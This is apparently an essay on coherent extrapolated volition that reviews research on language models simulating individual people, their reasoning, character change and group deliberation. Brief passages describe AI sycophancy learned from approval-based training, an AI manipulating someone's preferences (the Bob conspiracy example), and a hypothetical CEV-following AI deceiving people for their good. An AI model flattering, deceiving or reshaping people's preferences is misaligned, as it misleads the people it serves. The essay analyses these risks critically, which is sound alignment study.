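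*Positive Alignment* is closer to the advisory view. It distinguishes guidance that people consent to from goals that someone else defines for them. One person could authorise an AI to help him act in line with his deeper goals, while another might want one that just follows instructions. This works well for a farmer who can listen to two versions of himself and then choose, although the AI would still have to decide which version he hears first. It's harder for a superintelligence that has to act before billions of people have chosen anything.

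### What each remedy costs

If the AI has to act anyway, the simplest remedy is to apply the operations in a fixed order. List thinks that letting earlier decisions bind later ones is most plausible when the order reflects which considerations are weightier. The strongest case is for putting facts first, since it is relatively clear why a want that depends on a false belief should lose authority. A public rule would also stop the AI from picking a convenient order for each person. But with facts first, the shopkeeper might lose her wish to be trusting before she could discover what it was worth to her. There is also no equally good argument for where to put character and society, so whoever fixed the rest of the order would influence everyone's results through that choice.

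A more cautious AI could act only when every order gives the same result. This fits Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open where an extrapolation has several end points, but the AI might rarely act. Four operations have 24 possible orders. If a want had a 95% chance of surviving each order, independently of the others, it would have only a 29% chance of surviving all 24. The real results would be correlated, so 29% is too low, but requiring unanimity can only reduce the number of wants the AI acts on. Waiting can also harm people, such as the farmer's nephew.

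Yudkowsky considered a more permissive rule, under which the AI extrapolates far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to cohere without conflicting with warnings from further away. If that fails, it tries one other order of evaluation, and if that also fails, it gives up. He stresses that the AI tries only two orders, which limits the risk of finding agreement just by trying many. If each order had an independent 20% chance of producing agreement by luck, trying two would produce a lucky agreement 36% of the time, and trying all 24 would do so more than 99% of the time. Under his rule, the AI would act more often than if unanimity were required, but it would sometimes act on an agreement that the other order wouldn't have produced.

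The AI could also give each order a weight. With only facts and character to consider, let $p$ be the weight on putting facts first. The farmer's average leaning is then

$$0.8p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.4p$$

which reaches 0.5 when $p$ is 0.25. So he lets his daughter go if facts first gets at least a quarter of the weight. But if the AI counts the verdicts instead of averaging the leanings, facts first needs more than half. With a weight of 0.4, the two methods give opposite answers. Weighting always produces a decision, but someone has to choose the weights and the method, and neither comes from the farmer.

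Another approach is to set some requirements that the operations can't override in any order. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a position paper, proposes a minimum standard for AI systems that includes honesty and takes priority even over extrapolated wants. An AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity would approve of some well-meant deception, but the minimum standard would forbid this whatever order had led to the conclusion. The paper defends these requirements as necessary means to almost any set of goals, rather than as final values.

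This protects the farmer from an AI that tells him a comforting lie about his daughter. It doesn't help choose between 0.8 and 0.4, since an honest AI could produce either. The designers also have to choose the standard without guidance from anyone's volition. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into CEV for this reason, and thought that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's volition would add its own bill of rights.

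His own remedy is the rule that distance weakens "do this" much faster than "don't". To give a rough idea with invented rates, suppose each step away from the present person halves the force of an instruction but takes only a tenth off a warning. After five steps, the instruction has 3% of its original force and the warning has 59%. Yudkowsky also requires less agreement to avoid a narrow range of futures than to steer into one. (He later demoted these rules to his long-term arrangement, so they may not apply to the first extrapolation at all.)

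For the farmer, this is probably the most useful remedy. The version of him at 0.8 wants to help his daughter stay in town, and warns against pressing her to come home. The version at 0.4 wants her to take over, and warns against selling the land to strangers. Although their wishes conflict, the AI could respect both warnings by helping him keep the land and discouraging him from pressing her, without deciding which version is right.

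That result is partly luck, because it depends on what counts as an instruction. The farmer at 0.4 could just as well say, "Don't let my daughter abandon the farm," and then the two warnings would contradict each other. To tell a real warning from a reworded instruction, the AI needs a baseline of what would happen if it did nothing, and any baseline like that favours the status quo.

The rule also gives distant selves a veto that nobody alive can evaluate. Yudkowsky suggests that people may one day be horrified that anyone kept chimpanzees in cages. A sufficiently distant version of the farmer might feel the same about dairy cows. His warning would keep much of its force, and the farmer, his daughter and his nephew would have to give up the herd without understanding why.

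## What an AI could simulate: responses to facts and arguments

An AI that applied the operations in six orders, or in sixteen combinations, would have to predict each time how a man would react to something that has never happened to him. Researchers have started to test a crude version of this with language models, the systems behind chatbots, by having them play particular real people. Whether an AI could feasibly simulate an operation depends on four things:

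- whether anyone has the necessary data about the person;
- whether the operation has a definition precise enough to run;
- whether anyone can check the prediction against real people;
- what harm running it could do.

A simulation in which a farmer learns what his land will earn is easy to define, and it can be checked fairly well against the real farmer's reaction to the same news. A simulation of him thinking for a year is much harder to define, and checking it would take a year.

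### Building and scoring a simulated respondent

A simulated respondent is a language model that uses data about a real person to predict that person's answers. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated respondents built for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours about their life and views on society. Participants also answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments.

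To predict an answer, the researchers put the person's interview, survey answers or both into the model's prompt, told it to imitate that person, and asked the question. They withheld the person's own answer to it and removed questions that overlapped too much with the interview. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the same answer as the person. Since people don't always agree with themselves, the researchers also asked everyone again two weeks later. These are the results from the latest version of the study, which uses the 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5:

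| Source of the prediction | Matching answers on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given only demographic data | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide the model's score by the person's own consistency. Here that gives 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure. The model's improvement over that baseline is more informative. With the interview and survey data, its score is about two thirds of the way from the baseline to the person's own consistency.

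The necessary data seem fairly easy to collect, at least for questions like these. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews contain the answers to about one question in ten and give the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

But these questions are about what people think now. An interview can record that the farmer wants his daughter to take over without showing how he would react to bad news about the farm. Better evidence would be how he reacted to bad news in the past, but few people keep a record of that. The economic games are another reason for caution, because the interviews and surveys didn't help at all there, and the model predicted people's choices no better than guessing the average choice for everyone.

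### Respondents who already know too much

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" (simulated respondents) of people who had already answered more than 500 questions. Then they invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury goods.

Accuracy was one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, but the correlation between their answers and people's averaged only 0.20.

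Two models can have the same average error even when only one of them ranks people correctly. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is also off by one point each time, but it correctly predicts which person feels less in control. An AI extrapolating someone's volition needs to do well on both measures, because it has to predict where that person stands as well as how he compares with his neighbours.

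Peng and colleagues were also cautious about the original 2024 version of Park's study, which reported that simulations predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own. Outsiders couldn't get the data, so they couldn't tell how far the interviews had already covered the test questions. Some of this pessimism now looks out of date. In the newer version, simulations with interview and survey data agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation, which had no personal data, 64% of the time. Simulations with only demographic data were closer to the generic one.

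In 2025, Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a model trained specifically on human behaviour. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) quotes their claim that it can predict and simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in language", and notes that critics have already questioned what exactly it predicts. Peng and colleagues got worse results when they built their twins on Centaur than when they used a general-purpose GPT model. They suggest that the model underneath Centaur or their own formatting may have been the reason, so the comparison doesn't settle whether training on human behaviour helps.

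The twins tended to know the answer to every question that had an objectively correct one, unlike the people they represented. This distortion matters especially for the "knew more" condition. The twins were also more rational than people in several other ways, and Park and colleagues found that richer data did not reduce this excess rationality in the economic games.

To find out whether a want depends on ignorance, the AI has to simulate a person who lacks the relevant facts. If the simulated farmer already knows what the farm will earn, telling him changes nothing, and the AI will wrongly conclude that his want survives the news. Simulating a farmer who is too rational causes the same problem when the AI tests the "thought faster" condition, because he has done some of the extra thinking before the test begins.

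### An average shift and one person's shift

Language models have done much better at predicting experiments. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how people would respond in each condition, and the difference between conditions was the predicted effect. Predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, and GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. The later version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and includes many studies published after GPT-4's training data ended.

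A correlation of 0.85 means that GPT-4 was good at telling which messages would move people more on average. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 could tell whom they would move. Let $W_i$ be the strength of person $i$'s want. The effect of a fact on that person is

$$\Delta_i = W_i(\text{told}) - W_i(\text{not told})$$

and an experiment estimates the average of $\Delta_i$ over everyone. Suppose a bleak forecast lowers farmers' average wish for their children to take over from 0.5 to 0.4. Perhaps every farmer's wish fell by 0.1. Perhaps one in five fell by 0.5 and the rest didn't move. Or perhaps 30% fell by 0.5 and 10% rose by 0.5, because they resented the advice. The averages are the same in all three cases, but an AI that has to extrapolate one particular farmer needs to know which case is his.

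GPT-4 had trouble even with large groups of people. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) points out that its predictions correlated only weakly with differences in effects between demographic groups, and with the results of field experiments. GPT-4 is now an old model, but *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) still treats it as unresolved whether digital twins contain enough information about specific individuals to be useful in later studies, and recommends testing this separately for each quantity researchers want to estimate.

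Simulated answers can also look realistic but change in the wrong way when the model is given a new message. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tested whether a model was responding to what a message said by altering the texts of three messages about climate change and running the simulations again. That's a sensible check for CEV too. If the simulated farmer gives up his plan after hearing about his daughter's unhappiness, he shouldn't also give it up after hearing about the price of fertiliser in another country.

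The size of a change matters as well as its direction. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the effects in the best simulations correlated at 0.92 with the real effects but were overstated by a median factor of 4.9, partly because simulated people vary too little, which makes any difference between groups look large. Five experiments are too few to conclude much from the correlation. The exaggeration is more worrying, because an AI that overstated effects this much could decide that a fact had eliminated a want when the fact had barely weakened it.

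A prediction about one person is hard to check because nobody can observe the same farmer both told and not told at the same moment. Someone could ask him before and after, but Park's participants changed about one answer in five within two weeks without anyone trying to persuade them. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the news had any effect. Asking several related questions repeatedly over some weeks would give better evidence.

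### Working out wants from other wants

An AI could avoid some of these problems if it could work out what the farmer wants from his reasons instead of having to imitate his answers. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that this is often possible. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, though he has never met the cousin or seen how he behaves around scorpions. He infers it from other things the cousin surely values, such as his health.

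His other example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. An AI that learned only from her behaviour might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated. In fact she values the vaccine because she thinks it will keep her from getting the flu. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is how much the person values $o$ for its own sake. The impact of $o$ on a further outcome $x_i$ is the difference $o$ makes to the expected value of $x_i$, according to the person's beliefs.

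The AI can therefore simulate "knew more" by replacing the person's probabilities with better ones and recalculating. Suppose the farmer gives his daughter's financial security a value of 100. He thinks she has a 90% chance of it on the farm and 70% as a teacher, so counting security alone, he values her taking over at 20 more than her teaching. He also values having her home at 15 for its own sake, which brings the total to 35. If her real chance of security on the farm is 40%, the 20 becomes −30 and the total becomes −15, so he no longer wants her to take over.

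But another farmer could have the same total of 35 for different reasons. He values having her home at 50, but he already suspects that farming would make her less secure, which counts for −15. After the same correction his total is 20, so he still wants her to come. Perhaps neither man has ever asked himself how much of his wish is about money. The AI can work out from the formula what it needs to find out, but it has to get the answer some other way.

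De Font-Reaulx thinks the structure of values makes them much easier to learn than many researchers assume, even for catastrophes that have never happened. That seems right for scorpions and catastrophes, where almost everyone's basic values agree. This structure helps less when people value different things for their own sake, which is when an extrapolation would be most useful. The method also requires consistent values, so it can't assign a value to each topping for the man whose pizza preferences are circular.

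He leaves open what an AI should do when a want rests on a false belief. His example is someone who smokes only because they think it is harmless. Under CEV, the AI would go by what the smoker would want if they knew better, but whose beliefs to use is a separate decision that can't be derived from the calculation.

### Whose reasoning the AI would run

An AI simulates a person's response to new facts by changing the simulated person's beliefs. To simulate more reasoning, it has to add thoughts the person has never had, and a language model may add its own instead of the ones the person would have.

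The forum post *Alignment* proposes giving a very good language model the goal of doing what some person, "having considered this carefully for a while", would have wanted. A commenter objected that a model trained to predict text will produce whatever text usually follows the prompt. If someone asks it for the blueprints of a working fusion power plant, the most likely continuation is fiction, because nobody has such blueprints. Similarly, there is no record of what that person would conclude after a year of careful thought.

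The objection applies to models with no further training. Developers train chatbots to give good answers as well as likely ones, which creates a different risk. A chatbot asked to think as the farmer for a year may reach the conclusion it was trained to treat as sensible and express it in his voice.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It uses data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark the replies that change their minds. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. They showed each reply separately to eight language models, told them to play the poster, and asked whether the reply had changed their view.

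The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, when guessing would have been wrong half the time. GPT-5.5 did best, so the poor result isn't just due to old models. Some models accepted too many arguments and others rejected too many, but they agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters. People responded more to new ideas and emotional appeals than the models did, and the models gave more weight to signs of credibility and to how closely a reply stayed to the original post.

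This is good evidence that the models had something like a shared way of judging arguments, which they used in place of the poster's. But they knew nothing about the poster except one post, so this isn't a fair test of what they could do with more data. A poster may also have ignored a good reply or not bothered to mark it. Still, the farmer's case would be harder in one respect, because simulating a year of thought would require the models to come up with arguments, not just judge one they were given.

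The wording of the task also mattered. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became more resistant to persuasion. A model that is really simulating the poster should give the same answer to "What would you conclude?" and "What would he conclude?" Until the answers match, the operation isn't defined precisely enough to run.

An AI could check whether it has substituted its own reasoning for the farmer's by simulating the same year of thought for the farmer, a man with the opposite values, and a model with no personal data. If all three reach the same conclusion, the reasoning was probably the model's own. They might also agree because any competent thinker should reach that conclusion, for example that the daughter can own the land and rent it out. The comparison is more useful where people can reasonably differ, such as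 on whether an only daughter is an exception to the rule that grown children choose their own work. If every simulated father lets his daughter go, whatever he is like, the simulation is probably applying the model's principles.

Even a perfect imitation of the farmer's present reasoning wouldn't determine how to extend it. Another commenter on the same post cites Richard Ngo's point that "there is no canonical way to scale" a person up. A more optimistic commenter guesses that the results would be fairly stable for someone twice as smart who thought for ten times as long, but might never settle on a single answer as the extra thought grew without limit. He would therefore stop at a moderate amount, which seems sensible and would also make the result easier for people to check.

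### Christiano's person with unlimited time

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to define the result of unlimited thought exactly. He built on what Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which is telling an AI how to find out what is valuable instead of telling it what is valuable. He didn't consider his version an adequate solution to controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results.

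The discussion thread *formalizing value extrapolation* explains the proposal, which starts from records of a person's brain and defines a model of the person as whatever a vast search would find to explain those records. It then places the modelled person in a hypothetical environment with unlimited computing power, where he can think for as long as he likes, create companions and study what the real AI is doing. Finally, he outputs a number, which the real AI tries to maximize.

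The AI only has to reason about what the person would probably do, without running a simulation. We can guess that he wouldn't reward an AI for torturing people, and an AI as intelligent as we are should be able to guess the same.

One commenter found a problem with that argument. Suppose the programmers replace the brain records with an encrypted version that only unlimited computing power could decrypt. The definition still picks out the same person and the same number, so torture is still bad according to it. But an AI that can't decrypt the records couldn't work this out from the definition alone. It would have to learn about people from other sources, and the accuracy of its predictions about them would matter again.

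Others worried that someone who spent years in a box answering a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill, and give the wrong answer out of spite. Someone who appears to be Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would probably begin by making himself a very pleasant environment and finding company. But he conceded that the person's values might change in other ways. For example, once the person realised that he was hypothetical, he might change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Another commenter expected the person to be distracted by an attractive simulated companion and put off the question forever.

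Christiano's proposal is precisely defined, unlike current simulations of reasoning, but it does worse on the other criteria. Nobody has brain records good enough for it, and nobody can check the result, since no real person has ever had unlimited time. If the AI ran the process in full detail, the modelled person might be able to suffer, possibly for a very long time. The proposal also doesn't test "thought faster" on its own, because the modelled person is free to change his own character or raise a new society before he answers.

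### Giving the farmer the facts and asking again

*Position* proposes checking an AI's accuracy with forecasting scores and calibration. If an AI is well calibrated, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To check competence, the paper proposes using results specified in advance, such as whether a business plan produces a working business. With these checks, people could find out within a few years whether the AI was right about the farm's income, but not whether it was right about what the farmer would want on hearing the forecast.

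The paper's contrast with CEV, whose output nobody can check today, holds for a full extrapolation but seems too strong for a short one, because someone can tell the farmer that the farm will lose money and see what he says. An easier method is to ask him what he would want if the farm were going to lose money. *Position* accepts that such questions are a real improvement on asking people only what they want now, but warns that people's existing beliefs can distort their answers. For example, the farmer might reply that the farm isn't going to lose money.

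A more thorough method is assisted reflection. The AI gives him the forecast, explains how sure it is, and finds the best arguments for and against his plan. It gives him time to think and asks him again the next week and the next month. He can question the forecast, raise something the AI hasn't considered, or tell it to stop. One commenter on *Alignment* guesses that anyone with an obedient AI would end up doing something like this, and sees it as the basic idea of CEV.

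The reasoning is then the farmer's own, though the AI still influences it by choosing what he hears. Hackenburg's persuasion experiments suggest that a long enough list of claims could persuade him even if many were false. A simulation would let the AI see how much its choices matter, because it can present the same facts in ten ways to ten copies of him. The real farmer can hear the news for the first time only once, so nobody can test how he would have responded had he heard the facts in a different order.

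Each method can also do harm. Suppose the daughter has told the AI in confidence that she dreads the farm. The AI could tell a simulated father without hurting the real one or breaking her confidence, at least until it acted on the result. But a model that accurately predicts which arguments would change his mind can also be used to manipulate him, and he may never learn that anyone built it. Simulations would also be more accurate for some people than for others. Peng's twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, although Park and colleagues found much smaller gaps with richer data. With assisted reflection, a person can at least notice when the AI has misunderstood him.

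Combining simulations with answers from real people is probably better than using either alone. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that replacing people with simulations is unreliable, and studies how to use the two together. Suppose 1,000 simulated farmers soften by an average of 0.25 after hearing the forecast. Researchers then give the forecast to 50 of the real farmers, who soften by an average of 0.07, while their simulations had predicted 0.27. The predictions were too high by 0.20, so the corrected average for all 1,000 is 0.05.

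How much this helps depends on how well the simulations predict individuals' answers. If simulated answers are free and researchers combine them with the real ones in the best way, a correlation of $r$ between the two reduces the number of real people they need by a fraction $r^2$. The reduction is only 4% at 0.20, the average correlation for Peng's twins, and would be 36% at 0.6. The correction applies only to the average, so the AI couldn't use it to determine whether this farmer is one of those who soften.

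The AI can use a simulation to choose what to ask the farmer about. It might try all 1,024 combinations of ten facts on the simulated farmer and find that two of them, the forecast and the nephew's interest in the land, have most of the effect on his answer. It could then tell the real farmer both facts and suggest a lease. The simulated farmer agreed at once, but the real one says he'll think about it because his nephew has owed him money for eleven years. The simulation didn't include the debt because he was too embarrassed to mention it in the interview.

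## What an AI could simulate: character change and shared history

The farmer was too embarrassed to tell the interviewer about his nephew's debt, and he may be just as reluctant to talk about his own faults. That reluctance would make it harder for an AI to simulate him as the man he wishes he were, because the simulation requires information about his second-order desires, how his character would change, and whether the changed man would endorse the result. The earlier four criteria apply here too: the available data, a precise definition, checks against real people, and harm.

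An interviewer can ask about second-order desires. The farmer might admit that he is too controlling, since he has already told his wife. Fred would be harder to interview, because he would sincerely say that he wants to protect people from Steve and wouldn't mention hatred. Even if the farmer honestly says he wishes he could leave his children alone, the AI still doesn't know how lenient he wants to become, or whether he would still want to change if it meant losing the farm. It could ask him again on different days, or ask his wife, although her own views about where their daughter should live could affect her answer.

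### How models portray a changing person

People's characters change somewhat after major life events, and psychologists have measured these changes in long-running studies. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these changes with those in simulated characters. They wrote 100 personality descriptions and had 11 language models play each character. Each model filled in a standard personality questionnaire in character, read that an event such as marriage or unemployment had happened, wrote a reflection on it, and filled in the questionnaire again.

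The characters changed about as often on traits where the human evidence shows no clear effect as on traits where it shows one. Across the models, the changes went in the human direction for 14 of 27 combinations of event and trait, and in the opposite direction for the other 13. Real people tend to become less conscientious after they retire, but all the models mostly made retired characters more conscientious. Only 11% to 16% of the changes were in the right direction and roughly the right size. The characters also varied much less in how they changed than people seem to, although the human benchmark is coarse.

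The models tended to make characters more agreeable after major events, even events that usually make people less agreeable. If an AI made the farmer more lenient and he then let his daughter go, this tendency might be the cause. The AI could check by simulating him after an unrelated event, such as a change of bank. If he softens then too, the AI can learn nothing from the softening about his wish to be lenient.

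Running the simulation again wouldn't expose these errors, because they are quite stable. In a follow-up with eight models, rewording the events left the direction of change the same in 80% to 93% of cases. But changes in the characters' questionnaire answers were almost unrelated to changes in what they chose in concrete situations, with correlations between 0.003 and 0.105. A correlation near 1 would be too much to expect, since questionnaires don't predict people's individual choices very well either. But CEV depends on what the changed farmer would want, and a model could describe him as far more lenient while still having him make the same decisions.

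Models also seem to simulate differences between people better than changes within one person. In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) had models rate the work engagement, creativity and trust of 300 invented employees over six simulated days. On average, the models got the direction of known relationships right 84% of the time, such as the link between conscientiousness and higher engagement. They failed to reproduce the correlations found within one person over time, and bigger models didn't reliably simulate day-to-day variation more realistically.

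A pattern across different people can be the reverse of the pattern within one person. People who run a lot have slower resting hearts, but anyone's heart beats faster during a run. Similarly, a model might correctly predict that gentle fathers rarely press their daughters to come home, but fail to predict what this father would do if he became gentler.

A model may also play the wrong person from the start. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, based about 1,200 characters on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They told three models which values each character held and had the characters discuss topics such as farm prices in pairs. Another model judged which values the characters expressed. On the stricter scoring, fewer than half of the characters expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations.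 Only 2% to 6% drifted after that. An AI that checked simulated people only for drift would therefore accept many whose values were wrong from the start.

The models seem to have inferred values from the characters' backgrounds. When the researchers removed details such as age and religion and kept only the assigned values, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 44% to 71%, though in a much smaller sample. The largest shift was towards what the survey calls survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, so the models weren't just giving every character a chatbot's liberal views. The many topics about wages, prices and pensions may have encouraged this shift. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

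### Why a changed self's approval proves little

Suppose the AI overcomes all this and simulates the more lenient farmer accurately. It asks him whether he is glad he changed, and he says yes. But he judges the change by his new character, and a farmer who had become more steadfast would probably be glad he changed too.

The changed man's approval tells the AI little. Suppose that changed selves approve of 95% of good changes and 85% of bad ones, and that the AI starts out thinking a change is equally likely to be good or bad. If the man approves, the probability that the change was good rises to only 53%. If he disapproves, it falls to 25%. With numbers like these, disapproval is much better evidence than approval, so the endorsement test is more useful for rejecting changes than for confirming them.

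Asking the farmer beforehand has a different weakness: he can approve only what he now understands. When he says he wants to be more lenient, he pictures himself keeping quiet at Sunday lunch. He may not foresee that he would also stop caring whether strangers buy the land.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state the problem mathematically. They write $R_\theta$ for how a person scores events while in state of mind $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the AI can change $\theta$, someone has to decide which $\theta$ to use for the scoring.

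In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total becomes positive with the third theory. If it uses only the final Bob's scores, the total is positive from the first. Using only the initial Bob's scores would stop the AI from showing him the theories, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, it will try to keep him one.

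We can't tell from the numbers alone that the AI is doing anything wrong. If the same scores came from a boy who hates his first reading lesson but loves every later one, they would describe a good education. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that a different story can reverse people's intuitions without any change in the mathematics. So a test based only on who approves of what, and when, can't distinguish growth from manipulation.

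Carroll and colleagues class CEV with approaches that judge everything from one privileged state of mind. They see nothing wrong with this if that state of mind is the right one, but someone has to choose it. Serving the chosen self can also destroy it, as happens with another of their characters, Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. An AI that served Derek's original self would make him a poet and keep him writing after he had come to hate it.

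They also consider a more cautious rule, under which the AI may act only if every state of mind the person could reach prefers the result to inaction, or is at least indifferent. In symbols, a plan $\pi$ has to satisfy

$$E\Big[\sum_t R_\theta \,\Big|\, \pi\Big] \;\ge\; E\Big[\sum_t R_\theta \,\Big|\, \text{no action}\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

This rule would stop the AI from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But the lenient and steadfast farmers disagree about nearly everything that matters here, so the AI could do very little for him. Carroll and colleagues concede that the rule sometimes allows only inaction.

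The way language models are trained is a further reason to distrust approval. Developers usually train them by having people compare answers and rewarding the ones people prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to letting the final Bob do the scoring, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. A model can therefore learn to win approval through flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. This is one explanation of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A sycophantic model might tell the real farmer what he hopes to hear, that his simulated self is delighted.

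The AI could look for this bias by also simulating changes that the farmer would hate, such as becoming more spiteful. If the simulated man is just as pleased with those, his approval of leniency is no evidence, whether the model is sycophantic or a spiteful man really would be pleased.

### Testing predictions on people who really changed

Nobody can make the farmer more lenient to see what he would then want, but some people change over the years, and panel surveys record their answers to the same questions repeatedly. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 15 rounds of Understanding Society, a large British panel, to simulate 100 of its respondents. They gave each simulation the life events that its respondent had reported in each round. They stored these events both as text and in small adjustments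 to the model, made separately for each person.

These simulations were modestly better than fixed profiles at matching how people's answers changed between rounds. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the mismatch fell from 0.39 to 0.33 for one model and from 0.36 to 0.34 for another, though the second drop could be due to chance.

This test is weaker than it may seem, because the measure compares whole populations. If 20 of the 100 people changed from yes to no, the simulation would get a perfect score even if it changed 20 different people. The simulations also received each round's events as they went along, whereas an AI extrapolating the farmer has no record of what will happen to him.

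A panel study could test the condition about character more directly. Researchers might ask several thousand people how they would like to change, interview them again ten years later, and see whether an AI had predicted who changed, what they then wanted and whether they were glad they had changed. They would have to score the predictions person by person. The test would still be only partial, because those who managed to change may have been unusual to begin with, and predicting their approval correctly wouldn't show that they were right to approve.

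### Simulated societies

To simulate a shared history, an AI must simulate many people who influence each other. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and others built a small simulated town whose residents, called "generative agents", are each a language model with a description and a memory. Each agent stores its experiences, draws broader conclusions from them, and uses both to decide what to do.

Atif and colleagues used a similar design on a larger scale. Their agents had 3,895 conversations, about six each, which is very little compared with thirty years in a valley. After each conversation, the model summarised what the agent had said, whether it had changed its position, and how this might affect its values. Later prompts included these summaries, so the agent could build on its past. All the conversations cost only about $450 with GPT-4o, so cost is no longer much of an obstacle to running a simulation.

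The resulting society differed from the real one. Characters with moderate values on both of the survey's dimensions made up 19.8% of the sample but only 7% to 13% of the simulated society. Characters who combined traditional values with survival values rose from 10% to between 18% and 39%. Some rare combinations also became more common, so the simulation didn't simply shrink the small groups. Most of the error was present from the first conversations, but an AI might mistake it for evidence that people lose their moderate views by talking to each other.

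### Simulated discussion compared with the real thing

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six fairly recent models against real Koreans. They first asked 640 simulated citizens about eight policy choices and compared the answers with national surveys. With their main model, the share choosing each option was off by 31 percentage points on average.

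Much of this was false consensus. Every simulated citizen preferred flexible working hours for parents to higher parental-leave pay, while 39% of real respondents preferred the higher pay. The simulation also did no better than chance at predicting which group would be more supportive, getting 49 of 110 comparisons right and 51 wrong. Its answers depended heavily on the prompt. Among real respondents, 51% preferred investing in renewable energy to investing in recycling. Among simulated citizens, the share was 12% when the model had a full description of each citizen, 76% when it had only demographic details, and 100% when the prompt was just "Korean citizen".

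The simulated citizens then debated in groups of six. They gave reasons and answered each other respectfully, and 35% to 50% of them changed sides. But when the researchers ran the same agents separately, so that each saw only its own earlier statements, like a person in Yudkowsky's padded cell, the groups ended up with nearly the same balance of opinion in five of the six models. A one-line reminder of each agent's starting position also prevented much of the change.

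The closest comparison is with a 2017 Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real respondents to the first survey. Among people who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. Initial support among the agents ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model, and after their debates a majority of agents opposed finishing the reactors under all six models.

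In a separate test, Jang and colleagues gave each agent an argument against its own position. In every model, fewer agents changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no stated source. When agents were told the argument was their own earlier statement, 81% to 93% changed sides. If the simulated farmer behaves like this, he will learn much more from his own notes than from the other families.

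The comparison is a bit unfair to the agents, because they had only five facts about each respondent and a much thinner discussion, without experts or moderators. Better data would probably improve their opening opinions, but it is less clear that it would make them take each other's arguments into account. Jang and colleagues suggest a more modest use for such debates, finding arguments and perspectives for people to consider. An AI could do this for the farmer by simulating a dozen farming families and showing him any reasons he hadn't thought of.

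Text may also leave out much of what people learn by living together. Leibo and colleagues are more optimistic than most about the basic method, because they model human decisions as a kind of pattern completion similar to what language models do. But they point out that people follow some norms they can't state precisely, such as how close to stand to someone, and that what counts as appropriate in a family depends on its history. The farmer's daughter may know from the way he puts down his cup that he has finished discussing the farm, and an interview is unlikely to record that.

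### Simulations that may be people

People often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if an AI could model people only by simulating them in so much detail that each simulation became a person. The AI could then wrong a simulated person just by working out what the real one wants. Current agents are far cruder than this, and Jang and colleagues state that simulated participants are not people. But the more accurate simulations that CEV seems to need might be closer to being people.

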